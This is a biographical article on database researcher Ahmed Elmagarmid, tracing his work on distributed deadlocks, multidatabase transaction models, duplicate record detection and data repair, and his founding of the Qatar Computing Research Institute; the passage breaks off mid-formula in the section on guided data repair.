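# Ahmed Elmagarmid: database researcher and founding director of the Qatar Computing Research Institute

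## From Ohio State to Purdue: transactions across separate databases, 1977 to the 1990s

Ahmed K. Elmagarmid (born 1954) is a Libyan-born Qatari computer scientist who works on databases. He is the founding executive director of the Qatar Computing Research Institute (QCRI) in Doha, part of Hamad Bin Khalifa University (HBKU). His HBKU staff biography, *Dr. Ahmed Khalifa Elmagarmid*, also lists him as the university's acting vice president for research, an emeritus professor of Purdue University in Indiana and a former chief scientist at Hewlett-Packard. Before he researched data quality, founded QCRI and took part in Qatar's AI policy, he spent roughly a decade studying how to keep data correct when a transaction spans several databases with different owners.

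Elmagarmid earned a bachelor's degree in computer science at the University of Dayton in 1977, then a master's (1981) and a doctorate (1985) at Ohio State University, according to Purdue University's *Ahmed K. Elmagarmid*. He taught at Pennsylvania State University before joining Purdue in 1988, where he stayed for 22 years. Another biography, Aristotle University of Thessaloniki's *Prof. Ahmed Elmagarmid*, also lists a position at the University of Padova in Italy, without a date.

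### Deadlocks

A transaction is a group of database operations that must take effect completely or not at all. In a bank transfer, for instance, the withdrawal and the deposit must either both happen or both fail. Many databases use locks to keep transactions from interfering with each other. A transaction locks each record it uses, and any other transaction that needs the record has to wait. Elmagarmid's dissertation, *Deadlock detection and resolution in distributed processing systems* (1985), dealt with deadlocks, in which transactions wait for each other and none can proceed.

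Suppose transaction T1 moves money from account A to account B while T2 moves money from B to A. T1 locks A and T2 locks B. T1 then requests B, which T2 holds, and T2 requests A, which T1 holds. The two are in deadlock, because neither can finish until the other releases its lock, and neither will release its lock until it finishes. To find deadlocks, a detection algorithm keeps a graph with one node for each transaction and an arrow from each waiting transaction to the one that holds the lock. The algorithm follows the arrows, and if they lead back to the starting node, the transactions on that loop are in deadlock. Here the loop is T1 → T2 → T1. The system then aborts one of the two, undoes its changes and releases its locks. The other can now finish, and the aborted one can start again.

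If account A is on a computer in one city and account B is on a computer in another, the wait for A leaves the arrow T2 → T1 at the first site, and the wait for B leaves T1 → T2 at the second. Neither site's graph contains a loop, but the two graphs combined do. Elmagarmid's design gave each site a local detector and added one global detector. The local detectors passed on only the interactions that might cause a deadlock across sites and handled the rest themselves. Since the whole arrangement would fail if the global detector did, he added procedures for the loss of the detector, a site or a communication link. A longer abstract of *Deadlock detection and resolution in distributed processing systems* mentions further algorithms, including one that combines detection with avoidance, and guidelines for choosing which transaction to abort.

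In *Deadlock Detection Algorithms in Distributed Database Systems* (1986), Elmagarmid, Sheth and Liu considered a process that requests many resources at once, so that several arrows leave the same node and the search has to follow each one. They said a single central detector performs better than a fully distributed scheme but suffers from congestion, and proposed a partly distributed version to relieve it.

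The design in Elmagarmid's dissertation depends on sites reporting their waits to a detector. He next studied systems whose sites could not be counted on to send these reports.

### One transaction, several owners

A multidatabase system is software that lets users work across several existing databases, each of which stays under its owner's control. A travel agency that books through an airline's database and a hotel chain's database needs something like this, because the two companies built their databases independently and won't rebuild them for the agency. In *Quasi Serializability* (1989), Du and Elmagarmid divided this autonomy into three parts. Each owner chooses its own data model and method of managing transactions, decides what information to give out and when, and is free to commit or restart any transaction at its site.

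The difficulty is in meeting the ordinary standard of correctness, serializability, which requires that transactions running at the same time give the same result as running them one after another in some order. A single database can enforce this because every transaction passes through it. In a multidatabase system, a coordinator submits the *global* transactions, which use more than one database, but each company also runs its own *local* transactions, which the coordinator has no record of.

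*Overview of Multidatabase Transaction Management* (Breitbart, Garcia-Molina and Silberschatz, 1992) shows the consequence with an example, adapted here to use fares and room rates in place of abstract data items. The airline stores fares *a* and *b*, and the hotel stores rates *c* and *d*. Global transaction G1 reads *a* and *c*, and G2 reads *b* and *d*. Meanwhile, local transaction L1 raises both fares, and L2, also local, raises both rates.

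| | Airline database | Hotel database |
|---|---|---|
| Order of events | G1 reads *a* (old fare) | L2 raises *c* |
| | L1 raises *a* and *b* | G1 reads *c* (new rate) |
| | G2 reads *b* (new fare) | G2 reads *d* (old rate) |
| | | L2 raises *d* |
| Equivalent serial order | G1, L1, G2 | G2, L2, G1 |

Each database is correct on its own, since its history matches a serial order. But G1 comes before G2 in the airline's order and after it in the hotel's, so no single order of the four transactions fits both. G1 has combined an old fare with a new rate, and G2 has combined a new fare with an old rate.

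In this example, G1 can finish at both sites before G2 begins at either. Running global transactions strictly one at a time is about the most cautious thing a coordinator can do, but it fails here. G1 and G2 share no data and conflict only through L1 and L2. *Generalized quasi serializability theory*, a later paper from the same line of work, states more generally that a coordinator that controls only the submission of global transactions cannot, as a rule, guarantee global serializability.

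### Quasi-serializability

Du and Elmagarmid responded by lowering the standard to one that a coordinator could meet. They called a global history, meaning the ordered record of operations at all the sites, *quasi serial* under two conditions:

1. The history at every single site is serializable.
2. There is one order of all the global transactions such that, wherever Gi comes before Gj in that order, all of Gi's operations come before all of Gj's at every site where both appear.

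A history is *quasi-serializable* if it is equivalent to a quasi serial one, meaning that both contain the same operations and order every pair of conflicting operations the same way. (Two operations conflict if they use the same data item and at least one of them writes it.) Local transactions may come anywhere in the order, as long as each site's own history is serializable. The history in the fares example is quasi-serializable because G1 precedes G2 at both sites.

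Quasi-serializability also has a graph test, much like the one for deadlocks. Only the global transactions are nodes. An arrow runs from Gi to Gj if an operation of Gi conflicts with a later one of Gj at some site, either directly or through a chain of other operations there. Du and Elmagarmid proved that a global history is quasi-serializable exactly when every local history is serializable and this graph has no loop.

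Without the chains, the test would accept some histories it should reject. In one of the paper's examples, G1 writes an item at the first site and G2 reads it. At the second site, G2 writes an item, a local transaction copies it into another item, and G1 reads the copy. Each global transaction has now read part of the other's output. Both local histories are serializable, but the graph has arrows in both directions between G1 and G2, so the global history fails the test.

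The case for accepting a result that no serial order could produce rests on two assumptions beyond local autonomy. The first is that no integrity constraint connects data at different sites, such as a rule that fares and room rates must rise together. The second is that the parts of a global transaction at different sites do not depend on each other's values. G2 may read a fare at the airline and write a price at the hotel, but it may not compute the price from the fare. Under these conditions, nothing L1 did at the airline can influence L2 at the hotel, and their relative order makes no difference to either. If G2 did use the fare to set the price, the two local transactions would no longer be independent and the argument would fail. Du and Elmagarmid said that the argument may also fail in an ordinary distributed database, where the parts of a transaction can communicate, and they noted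 that other researchers believed some constraints across sites were necessary.

The criterion did prove useful for analyzing one existing method, altruistic locking. Under this method, a global transaction locks whole sites and may release a site before it has finished at the others. Until it finishes, any other transaction that uses a site it has released may use only sites it has released. Alonso, Garcia-Molina and Salem, who designed the method in 1987, believed it guaranteed serializability. Du and Elmagarmid gave a counterexample and then proved that every history the method allows is quasi-serializable.

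Enforcing the criterion in general was harder. In 1989 the only obvious method they could offer was to submit global transactions one at a time, which wastes much of the freedom that the weaker standard allows. *Maintaining quasi serializability in multidatabase systems* (Du, Elmagarmid and Kim, 1991) presented a better scheduler, which sorts global transactions into groups whose members affect each other in a consistent direction, then executes the groups separately and in the same order at every site. Du argued in a doctoral thesis advised by Elmagarmid, *Maintaining multidatabase consistency*, that such methods respect local autonomy, allow more transactions to run at once and abort fewer of them than methods based on full serializability.

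Breitbart and colleagues preferred a looser rule than quasi-serializability. Their rule, two-level serializability, requires that each local history be serializable and that the global transactions, considered without the local ones, be serializable too. Every quasi-serializable schedule meets this rule. They saw no advantage in the stricter version and thought quasi-serializable schedules "only of historical interest". That seems a little harsh, because quasi-serializability excludes a history that the looser rule allows, the one in which G1 and G2 each read part of the other's output, one of them through a local copy. The two groups disagreed about what counts as damage. Breitbart and colleagues mostly asked whether the data still obeyed their constraints, while Du and Elmagarmid also wanted to prevent transactions from influencing each other in both directions.

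A more practical objection is that full serializability was sometimes possible. Breitbart and colleagues described holding a transaction's locks until it commits as the most popular arrangement in practice. If every database does this, the coordinator only has to delay a global transaction's commits until all its reads and writes are done. In the fares example, the hotel database would then have made G1 wait for L2. But this works only where owners let an outsider decide when to commit. It also brings back deadlock across sites, this time among databases that may not report which transactions are waiting for which.

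### Flexible transactions and InterBase

Quasi-serializability was meant for InterBase, the project in which Elmagarmid's group built an experimental multidatabase system. The project seems to have begun before he moved to Purdue, since Du and Elmagarmid cite a report on it from Pennsylvania State University dated May 1988. The National Science Foundation supported the work at Purdue through the Presidential Young Investigator Award that he received that year, alongside grants from AT&T, Tektronix and Mobil. By 1990 the prototype linked four database products, Ingres, GURU, Sybase and dBASE IV, on different machines and operating systems. (The commercial database with the same name is a different system, which Jim Starkey developed in 1984, as the *InterBase* entry in the online Encyclopedia of Database Systems records.)

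Even with the ordering problem settled, an all-or-nothing transaction works poorly across separate databases, because one slow database delays the whole transaction and one refusal makes it fail. In *A Multidatabase Transaction Model for InterBase* (1990), Elmagarmid, Leu and colleagues therefore changed what a global transaction could contain. Yungho Leu calls the result a flex transaction in the thesis *Flexible transaction management in the InterBase project*.

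The paper's example is booking a trip. The agent tries Northwest for a ticket and turns to United only if Northwest fails. Once there is a ticket, the agent rents a car from Hertz, then books a room at the Sheraton, or at the Hilton if the Sheraton fails, or at the Ramada if both do. The airline steps may run only between 8 a.m. and 5 p.m. The whole booking has full value if it finishes within twelve hours and half value if it finishes within twenty-four. After that it has no value, and the system abandons it.

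Each step is also either compensatable or non-compensatable. A later transaction can undo a *compensatable* step in substance, as a cancellation undoes a room reservation, so the step may commit without waiting for the rest of the trip. The tickets in the example are non-compensatable, so the airline's database must hold the purchase in a prepared state, ready to commit, until the coordinator decides. Jim Gray had suggested compensating transactions in 1981, and "sagas", a 1987 design, consisted only of compensatable steps. The new model allowed both types in one transaction.

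The coordinator tracks each step with a letter: N for not yet submitted, E for executing, S for succeeded and F for failed. Suppose Northwest has no seat, United has one, Hertz confirms, the Sheraton is full and the Hilton has a room. In the order Northwest, United, Hertz, Hilton, Sheraton, Ramada, the state is (F, S, S, S, F, N). This is one of six acceptable states the agent listed in advance, one for each pairing of an airline with a hotel, so the coordinator tells United to commit and the trip is booked. If all three hotels had failed, no acceptable state would have been possible. The coordinator would have aborted the prepared ticket and run a compensating transaction to cancel the car, which Hertz had already committed.

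The model formally defines a transaction as a set of steps, a partial order on them, the conditions on which earlier steps must have succeeded or failed before each can start, the conditions on time, the set of acceptable states and the value function. The group translated this definition into a Petri net, a graph in which tokens advance as steps succeed. The positions of the tokens and the conditions determine which steps the scheduler may submit next.

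The model's weak point is the prepared state. A database in that state must commit on request and can no longer abort the transaction on its own, so it loses part of the autonomy that the project started from. Breitbart and colleagues reported in 1992 that researchers were still arguing over whether independent owners would ever agree to this for outsiders. Compensation also has a drawback, since other customers may find a hotel full because of a reservation that is cancelled an hour later. The two Purdue proposals also need further work to fit together, because the 1990 model lets one step wait for another's results, a kind of dependency that the 1989 argument excluded for simplicity. Elmagarmid and colleagues left concurrency control and recovery under the new model to later research.

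Another thesis Elmagarmid supervised, *InterBase*, reported an initial performance evaluation and concluded that the system was feasible in many distributed applications. In *An InterBase System at BNR*, Bukhres, Chen and Pezzoli (1993) described an installation at Bell Northern Research, a telecommunications laboratory for which Elmagarmid also consulted.

### The Indiana Center, the journal and the books

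At Purdue, Elmagarmid directed the Indiana Center for Database Systems. Ouzzani, Aref and colleagues (2005), in *The Indiana Center for Database Systems at Purdue University*, write that it was founded in 1990 with an initial grant from the State of Indiana's Corporation of Science and Technology, and that by 2005 it had nine faculty members and about thirty researchers in all. Some biographical accounts say Elmagarmid made it the largest academic database group in the United States, but this cannot be confirmed without figures for other universities. In the abstract of their 2005 report, the center's members describe only an ambition to become a world-class center, and Purdue University's *Indiana Center for Database Systems (ICDS)* calls it "a leading database research center".

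Elmagarmid also became editor-in-chief of the journal *Distributed and Parallel Databases*. His edited volume *Database Transaction Models for Advanced Applications* (1992) collected alternatives to the classical transaction from several research groups, including the ConTract model of Helmut Wächter and Andreas Reuter. He edited *Object-Oriented Multidatabase Systems* (1995) with Omran Bukhres, who had helped describe the Bell Northern installation. He edited *Management of Heterogeneous and Autonomous Database Systems* (1998) with two earlier co-authors, Amit Sheth from the deadlock work and Marek Rusinkiewicz from the 1990 transaction model.

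## Data quality, Hewlett-Packard and duplicate records, 1994 to 2010

Combining separate databases raises a different problem from keeping transactions correct. An airline may list a passenger as "Jonathan Richard Smith" while a hotel lists the same person as "John R. Smith", with no shared customer number to connect the two. Elmagarmid's research moved toward data quality problems like this one. Data quality refers to how accurate, complete, consistent and free of duplicates stored data are. Practical jobs seem to have led him to this work, although the evidence for the earliest jobs is thin.

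### Tax records and telephone bills

Some biographical accounts say that in 1994 Elmagarmid worked with SOGEI, an Italian state computing company, on data quality standards for the Italian Treasury, and that he advised the Italian authority that oversaw computing in public administration. Independent confirmation is lacking. The closest evidence is a later case study. *Improving data quality in practice* (Missier, Lalk and colleagues, 2003) measured duplicate records and wrong or outdated addresses in the Ministry of Finances' taxpayer data. Elmagarmid did not co-write it, but his frequent collaborator Vassilios Verykios did, and it appeared in *Distributed and Parallel Databases*, the journal Elmagarmid edited. The study shows that people close to him worked on Italian tax data, but not what he did in 1994.

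His connection with Telcordia Technologies, a telecommunications company formerly called Bellcore, is better documented. According to the same accounts, he was its chief of data quality and worked on the billing system for 1-800 numbers. Purdue University lists Telcordia only as a consulting client. But in late 2000 he and the statistician Jerome Sacks chaired the organizing committee of a data quality workshop at Telcordia's corporate center in New Jersey (Karr, Sanil and colleagues, 2001, *Affiliates Workshop on Data Quality*).

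Munir Cochinwala of Telcordia told the workshop about three jobs that required matching records from different sources: comparing customers' network usage with their bills, linking the customer databases of merged companies, and linking the sales records of magazine wholesalers and retailers. A speaker from AT&T described a stream of more than 300 million call records a day from over 400 switches, far too many to check by hand. Karr and colleagues concluded that data quality could in principle be measured and improved, but that the techniques and software to do so were missing.

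### Hewlett-Packard

Elmagarmid was also a chief scientist at Hewlett-Packard (HP), according to his biographies. Purdue University says he worked in HP's Office of Strategy and Technology, where he was responsible for software strategy as a member of the chief technology officer's staff, contributed to company-wide product roadmaps and served on HP's technology council. Qatar University's *Ahmed Elmagarmid* says the job was at headquarters in Palo Alto, California. Other accounts say that HP appointed him while it was acquiring Compaq, and that he worked on web services strategy and advised on competitors and possible acquisitions.

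Sources other than his biographies confirm that the office existed, but not that Elmagarmid worked there. eWeek's *HP/Compaq Executive Appointments* lists the executives who would report there to Shane Robison, the chief technology officer. HP completed its $18.5 billion acquisition of Compaq in May 2002, according to eWeek. Elmagarmid's own dates remain uncertain. Purdue University's computer science report for 2001–02 lists his consulting clients and the two centers he directed, but not HP. His entry the following year was almost the same and still listed papers as "submitted, 2001", so the omission may only mean that nobody had updated it.

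Richard DeMillo, who had held an academic position at Purdue, is a possible link to the HP appointment, though it is unclear whether he had any part in it. The World Economic Forum's *Richard DeMillo* describes him as HP's first chief technology officer and as a chief scientist of QCRI, the institute Elmagarmid later founded.

### Comparing fields

Cochinwala's three examples all involve duplicate record detection, which means finding non-identical records that describe the same person or thing. Statisticians had studied this problem for over fifty years as record linkage, database researchers called it merge-purge or deduplication, and AI researchers called it name matching or database hardening. Elmagarmid, Ipeirotis and Verykios (2007), in *Duplicate Record Detection*, brought this work together in one survey. They concentrated on records already divided into fields, such as name and address,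 and left out references to people in running text.

Before matching records, a program splits each entry into parts, converts them to common data types and rewrites them in a standard format, so that "44 West Fourth Street" and "44 W. 4th St." become the same string. This takes little computation and makes two records identical if they differed only in how the address was written. The program also has to identify which columns correspond, since comparing surnames with addresses would be useless.

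Misspellings survive this step, and the survey covers many ways of measuring how similar two strings are. Four of them can be applied to "Johnson" and the typing error "Jonhson":

- **Edit distance** is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one string into the other. Here it is 2, because replacing *h* with *n* and *n* with *h* is enough.
- **The Jaro metric**, designed for names, rewards characters that occur in both strings at nearby positions. If the strings have lengths *a* and *b* and share *c* such characters, *t* of which are out of order, the score is ⅓ × (*c*/*a* + *c*/*b* + (*c* − *t*/2)/*c*). Here *a*, *b* and *c* are 7 and *t* is 2, which gives 0.95 out of 1.
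- **Q-grams** are all the substrings of length *q*. With *q* = 2 and a padding character at each end, each name has eight of them, and the two names share five.
- **Soundex** keeps the first letter and turns the following consonants into at most three digits, with one digit for each group of similar sounds. Both names become J525.

Each measure suits some errors better than others. Edit distance works badly for shortened names like "John R. Smith", so a variant called affine gap distance gives a smaller penalty for extending a gap than for opening one. Soundex discards vowels, so it works badly for many East Asian names. Lee, Li and Liu, for example, all become L000. Elmagarmid and colleagues cite a comparison on New York State names in which Soundex was 95.99% accurate and NYSIIS, a code that keeps track of where vowels occur, was 98.72% accurate.

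To handle changes in word order, some measures compare whole words and give more weight to rare ones, so "IBM" counts for more than "Inc." in a list of companies. They treat "John Smith" and "Smith, John" as equal, but they give "Compter Science Department" and "Deprtment of Computer Scence" a similarity of zero, because no word is spelled the same in both. Applying the same weights to q-grams instead of words handles both reordering and misspelling. Methods for comparing numbers were still primitive, and programs often compared them as text, which makes the years 1999 and 2000 look completely different.

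### Deciding whether two records match

Comparing every field of two records produces a list of agreements and disagreements, labeled *x* in the survey. The pair belongs either to the matches, *M*, or to the non-matches, *U*. The probabilistic method, which Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter formalized in 1969, uses the likelihood ratio *p*(*x*|*M*) / *p*(*x*|*U*), which is how many times as probable *x* is for a match as for a non-match.

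Suppose two records agree on surname and postcode but disagree on birth year, with these probabilities:

| Field | Result | Probability among matches | Probability among non-matches | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surname | agree | 0.90 | 0.01 | 90 |
| Postcode | agree | 0.95 | 0.05 | 19 |
| Birth year | disagree | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.0204 |

Multiplying the three ratios gives about 35, which is evidence for a match, but true matches are rare. Two tables of 1,000 people each form a million pairs, and even if everyone in one table also appears once in the other, only 1,000 of those pairs are matches. The odds of a match before any comparison are therefore 1 to 999. Multiplying by 35 raises them to about 35 to 999, or a chance of only about 3%. To make the fewest errors, the program should accept a pair only if its ratio is at least *p*(*U*)/*p*(*M*), here 999, so it should reject this one. If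 the birth years had agreed, the ratio would have been about 84,000 and the chance of a match almost 99%.

A missing birth year should not count as a disagreement. Leaving the field out gives a ratio of 1,710 and a 63% chance of a match, rather than 3%. Elmagarmid and colleagues describe a 1969 method that notes separately whether both records contain each field, so that the calculation can discount missing values.

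Multiplying the ratios assumes *conditional independence*, meaning that among matches, and separately among non-matches, agreement on one field doesn't change how likely agreement on another is. This assumption often fails for families. A father and son who live together are different people with the same surname and postcode. Under independence, both fields would agree in 0.05% of non-matches (0.01 × 0.05). If the real figure were 0.2% because of such families, the ratio in the example would fall from 35 to about 9. Still, the survey cites results by William Winkler of the US Census Bureau in which assuming independence worked only slightly less well than using a model that allowed fields to interact.

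The best threshold also depends on how much harm each kind of error does. If missing a true match did fifty times as much harm as a false match, the threshold would fall from 999 to about 20, and the program would accept the pair in the example. Fellegi and Sunter's method also allows a middle range, in which the program sends the pair to a person for review.

All of this requires the probabilities in the table, which can come from pairs that people have already labelled or from an expectation-maximization algorithm. The algorithm alternates between estimating how likely each pair is to be a match and updating the field probabilities from those estimates. Winkler found that its general version works well when, among other conditions, more than 5% of the pairs are matches, compared with 0.1% in the example.

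Learned methods use labelled pairs of records to train a general classifier, such as a decision tree. Cochinwala and colleagues found that a decision-tree algorithm made fewer errors than the two alternatives they tested. Pairs that obviously match or obviously don't are easy to collect, but a good classifier also needs difficult ones. The ALIAS system therefore starts with a few labelled pairs, classifies the easy cases itself and has a person label only those that would improve the classifier most.

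Classifying pairs separately can also produce contradictions. A program might match record A with B and A with C but decide that B and C are different people. Many systems put all three in one group. Finding the grouping that contradicts the fewest decisions is NP-complete, meaning that no known algorithm solves every large case efficiently, so researchers use approximations.

Distance-based methods need no labelled pairs. They combine the similarities of the fields into one distance and treat two records as duplicates if that distance is below a threshold. The threshold is hard to choose, since setting it from labelled pairs would give up the method's main advantage. Some distance-based methods also use related tables. "CA" and "California" have little text in common, but if San Francisco, Los Angeles and San Diego appear under both, the two names probably refer to the same state.

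Rule-based methods rely on an expert instead. A rule might match two employee records if the names are similar and the addresses are identical. Such systems are usually accurate but take a lot of work to build. According to Elmagarmid and colleagues, the usual practice was to generate rules from training data and then adjust them by hand.

### Avoiding most of the comparisons

Comparing every record in one table with every record in the other is too slow for large databases. *Blocking* divides the records into groups and compares only those in the same group. In the example, grouping by postcode reduces a million comparisons to about 50,900, assuming that non-matching pairs agree on postcode at the rate given in the table. It also misses 50 of the true matches (5%), because their postcodes differ.

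A second pass with a different field recovers most of the missed matches. Blocking on surname adds about 10,900 comparisons and, used alone, misses 100 matches. If errors in the two fields are independent, both passes miss only about five matches. The surname groups also contain a much higher share of matches, about 8%, which helps with the estimation problem above. The blocking field is often a Soundex code, which would still put "Johnson" and "Jonhson" together.

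The *sorted neighbourhood* method sorts all the records into one list by a key, such as surname followed by postcode. A window of fixed size then moves down the list, and the program compares each new record with the others in the window. With 2,000 records and a window of ten, this takes about 18,000 comparisons. An error at the start of the key does the most damage, because "ohnson" would end up among the Os, far from "Johnson". The remedy is again to make several passes, each with a different key.

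*Canopies* use a quick test to form overlapping groups of records before running a slower one. For example, if two strings differ in length by four characters, their edit distance must be at least four, so a program looking for smaller distances can skip them. A program can also stop partway through comparing a pair. In the worked example, once surname and postcode both disagree, even an identical birth year could not raise the ratio above 0.3, so the program can skip that check.

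### What the survey left open

Elmagarmid and colleagues could not say which methods were best. Researchers had no large, validated collection of records on which to compare them, and a method that did well on one data set could do badly on another. Probabilistic inference was generally more accurate than quick, ad hoc methods, but it was practical only for data sets ten to a hundred times smaller. Elmagarmid and colleagues wanted methods that were both fast and accurate, and systems that could adjust as the data changed.

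Elmagarmid's group had already built TAILOR, a record linkage toolbox for people who did not know which method would suit their data. Mohamed Elfeky, Elmagarmid and Verykios presented it in 2002. TAILOR compared fields, decided which records matched and limited the number of comparisons in separate layers, so users could change one layer without rewriting the others. It also estimated the accuracy and completeness of each run. One of its methods automatically grouped similar comparison results and then needed labels for only a few pairs in each group.

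Language models have since made labelled pairs less necessary. By 2025, a user could give a general-purpose model two records as text and ask whether they described the same person. The model's training data may already have included the fact that CA stands for California, which earlier programs had to get from the records or from an expert. But running a large model on a million pairs is expensive, so blocking is still useful, and rare matches still cause the same trouble. If a model wrongly accepted 1% of the non-matches in the example, it would return 9,990 false pairs along with at most 1,000 true ones.

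Most of the methods in the survey also assume that one program can read both tables. But two hospitals may want to find the patients they have in common without showing each other the rest of their records. This problem is called private record linkage. It resembles the problem of separately owned databases that Elmagarmid studied in the 1980s, except that the owners want to protect the contents of their databases as well as their control over them. He published *Efficient Private Record Linkage* in 2009 with Mohamed Yakout and Mikhail Atallah, a security researcher at Purdue. Data cleaning, which means finding and repairing errors in stored data, later became a major subject for his institute in Doha.

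### The Cyber Center

In 2005 Elmagarmid became the first director of Purdue's Cyber Center, initially on an interim basis, according to Purdue University's *Annual Report 2004-05*. The center was meant to connect the university's computing resources and help researchers in other fields use them. At the launch he named sensors and wireless networks as a main area of work, according to Nextgov's *Purdue nurtures cyber infrastructure* (2005). A quarter of a $10 million grant from the Lilly Endowment, an Indiana foundation, was to pay for the first three years, and the university hoped to raise another $25 million from outside. Inside INdiana Business' *Research Hub Breaks Billion-Dollar Mark* puts the Lilly money at $25 million, but this covered several new centers.

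The National Science Foundation awarded Purdue $105 million for the George E. Brown, Jr. Network for Earthquake Engineering Simulation (NEES). Purdue Today (2009) called the award the largest in the university's history. Some biographical accounts call the Cyber Center the best-funded unit in Purdue's history because of this award, although it was for NEES. Purdue was to run the network's headquarters and connect 14 research sites that studied earthquakes and tsunamis, according to University of Texas at Austin's *$105 Million Award to Lead National Earthquake Engineering Network* (2009). Julio Ramirez, a professor of civil engineering, directed the network from 2009 to 2014, according to Purdue University's *Purdue leads multi-hazard research with $4.1 million NSF Award*.

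Purdue submitted the proposal through the Cyber Center while Elmagarmid was its director. The center has some claim to the award, since it existed to support projects like this one, which linked distant laboratories through shared computing. But the money was for running a national earthquake engineering network, so counting it as the center's own funding is misleading. The final sum was slightly lower. InformalScience's *The George E. Brown, Jr. Network for Earthquake Engineering Simulation (NEES)* lists $103,451,624.

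Elmagarmid gave up the directorship in 2010, the year he founded QCRI. The computer scientist Elisa Bertino replaced him as interim director that July and became permanent director in 2012. In *Cyber Center Names Bertino Director*, Fiorini (2012) still described Elmagarmid's job in Qatar as temporary.

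## Founding QCRI and its data research, 2010 to 2018

Elmagarmid's connection with Qatar began about five years before he moved there. Sheikha Moza bint Nasser, who chaired Qatar Foundation, the non-profit organization that later founded QCRI, wanted Arab scientists working abroad to help build research in the country. In Gulf News' *Qatar research body seeks expat Arab scientists*, Elmagarmid says he was among the scientists who came to Doha when she began contacting them in 2005. Some biographical accounts say he began advising the foundation in 2006. Both dates may be right. Zawya's press release *Over 80 Arab scientists working abroad to gather in Doha* (2011) describes a first meeting in 2005 and others in 2006 and 2007, while Sheikha Moza counted the 2006 meeting as the first symposium in her speech *Joint Qatar Foundation Annual Research Forum and Arab Expatriates Scientist Network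 Symposium* (2012).

At the 2007 meeting, the scientists planned three research institutes, one for computing, one for biomedicine, and one for energy and the environment. According to Hamad Bin Khalifa University's *Dr. Ahmed Elmagarmid*, he served on the committee of expatriates that did this planning. He also belonged to the Qatari Arab Joint Committee, in which four expatriate scientists and four Qataris refined the scope of the computing institute. He and Nabeel Al-Salem, the director of the expatriates' network, supervised a database of Arab scientists abroad. When QCRI opened, Elmagarmid said the database had about 5,000 records and would eventually have 10,000. The 2011 press release still gave the figure as about 5,000.

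According to his Purdue University profile, he was leading an effort by Qatar Foundation to establish an "Alkhwarizmi Institute for Computer and Information Science and Engineering", named after the ninth-century mathematician. This was very probably QCRI under another name, since the sponsor, leader and field are the same and the profile mentions his seat on the Joint Committee. However, no published account records a change of name.

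### The institute

Qatar Foundation's *Keeping Arabic Alive and Thriving in the Digital Age* says that Elmagarmid arrived to lead an institute that "existed only on paper". The foundation already had a science park that helped new companies and a fund that paid for university research, but it had no organization of its own for large computing problems that mattered to Qatar. QCRI was meant to fill that gap. "We are creating the labs and doing the research in-house," Elmagarmid told reporters. QCRI's first research fields were Arabic language technology, internet computing, data mining and the use of computers in scientific experiments.

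Qatar Foundation provided most of QCRI's funding. Published staff counts range from more than 90 to more than 100, but they are undated, so they can't show how quickly the institute grew.

In May 2012 Elmagarmid spoke about the institute's work at the Georgia Institute of Technology. His host, the Center for 21st Century Universities (2012), wrote that the institute's fields by then included social computing, cloud computing, data management and robotics. Al Jazeera, the news network based in Doha, was using the institute's social media research to cover places that had barred journalists, such as parts of Syria. The Qatar Computing Research Institute later listed several Arabic tools, including Farasa, which processes text, Shaheen, which translates dialects into English, and a speech transcription system that became part of the company Kanari AI.

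In October 2012 QCRI began a seven-year research program with the Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (CSAIL) at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). According to the press release, Zawya's *Agreement calls for joint IP rights and patent recognition* (2012), researchers from both sides would jointly submit proposals and lead every project, and both organizations would have rights to any inventions. Elmagarmid called the relationship "symmetric", though QCRI was only two years old. MIT News lists the planned subjects as distributed systems, data analytics, social computing and Arabic language technology. The project list at MIT CSAIL also includes work on diabetes and on images from humanitarian crises.

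According to the same press release, QCRI had already filed 53 patent applications and wanted to be among the top 20 research institutes in the world for such filings. It filed them in the United States, in Britain and under an international treaty, so some inventions may be counted more than once. The total is weak evidence of how many patents the institute eventually received or whether anyone used them.

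Gulf Times, citing a statement about Elmagarmid, reported that QCRI had launched its first start-up, Tamr, a US company that combines and cleans data from different sources. The newspaper did not say how much of Tamr's technology came from QCRI.

QCRI had become part of HBKU by December 2016, when the institute's researchers gave HBKU as their affiliation in a published paper. *Building a preeminent research lab in the Arab region* (2021), which Elmagarmid co-wrote, says that QCRI operated under the university while a research division of the foundation oversaw the day-to-day work of all three institutes.

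According to a conference biography, AICCSA's *Dr. Ahmed K. Elmagarmid*, Elmagarmid was also responsible for developing Qatar's national electronic health record system and wrote the research strategy for cybersecurity as a member of a national committee. The extent of his role has not been independently confirmed.

### Guided data repair

QCRI's data research grew directly out of Elmagarmid's work at Purdue. *Guided Data Repair* (Yakout, Elmagarmid and colleagues, 2011) presented GDR, a data cleaning method developed with funding from QCRI, Purdue's Cyber Center and the National Science Foundation. Earlier repair programs mostly chose corrections automatically and were designed to change as little of the data as possible. Automatic correction is risky with medical records, where a mistake can do harm, but a person can't check every suggested correction in a large database. GDR selects which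 suggestions a person should check.

The paper's example is a table of eight customers in Indiana. Five of them are enough to show the problem:

| Name | Entered by | Street | City | ZIP code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tom | H2 | Redwood Dr | Westville | 46360 |
| Jeff | H2 | Birch Parkway | Westville | 46360 |
| Rick | H2 | Birch Parkway | Westville | 46360 |
| Joe | H1 | Bell Avenue | Fort Wayne | 46391 |
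| Mark | H1 | Bell Avenue | Fort Wayne | 46825 |

GDR uses *conditional functional dependencies* to find errors. A functional dependency is a rule that the value of one field determines the value of another, and a conditional one applies only to certain records. Here, one rule requires every record with ZIP code 46360 to have Michigan City as its city, and another requires Westville for 46391. A third allows each street in Fort Wayne only one ZIP code.

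Joe's record breaks the second rule, because 46391 does not belong to Fort Wayne. It also breaks the third, because Mark lives on the same street and has a different ZIP code. Changing either Joe's city to Westville or his ZIP code to 46825 would remove both conflicts, so the rules alone do not determine which field to change.

GDR first scores each suggestion by how similar the new value is to the old one. It divides the edit distance by the length of the longer string and subtracts the result from 1. Changing 46391 to 46825 takes three replacements in five digits, for a score of 0.4. Changing "Fort Wayne" to "Westville" takes eight edits, and the longer name has ten characters, so the score is 0.2. The new ZIP code therefore scores higher, and it is the right answer in the paper's example, but a difference like this is weak evidence about where somebody lives.

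The next step is to put suggestions with the same new value for the same field into one group, so that a person can check them together. Tom, Jeff and Rick form a group because the suggestion for all three is Michigan City. GDR ranks the groups by how much it expects the data to improve if a person checks them:

expected gain = Σ (over rules) *w* × Σ (over suggestions) *p* × (*v* − *v*′) / *s*

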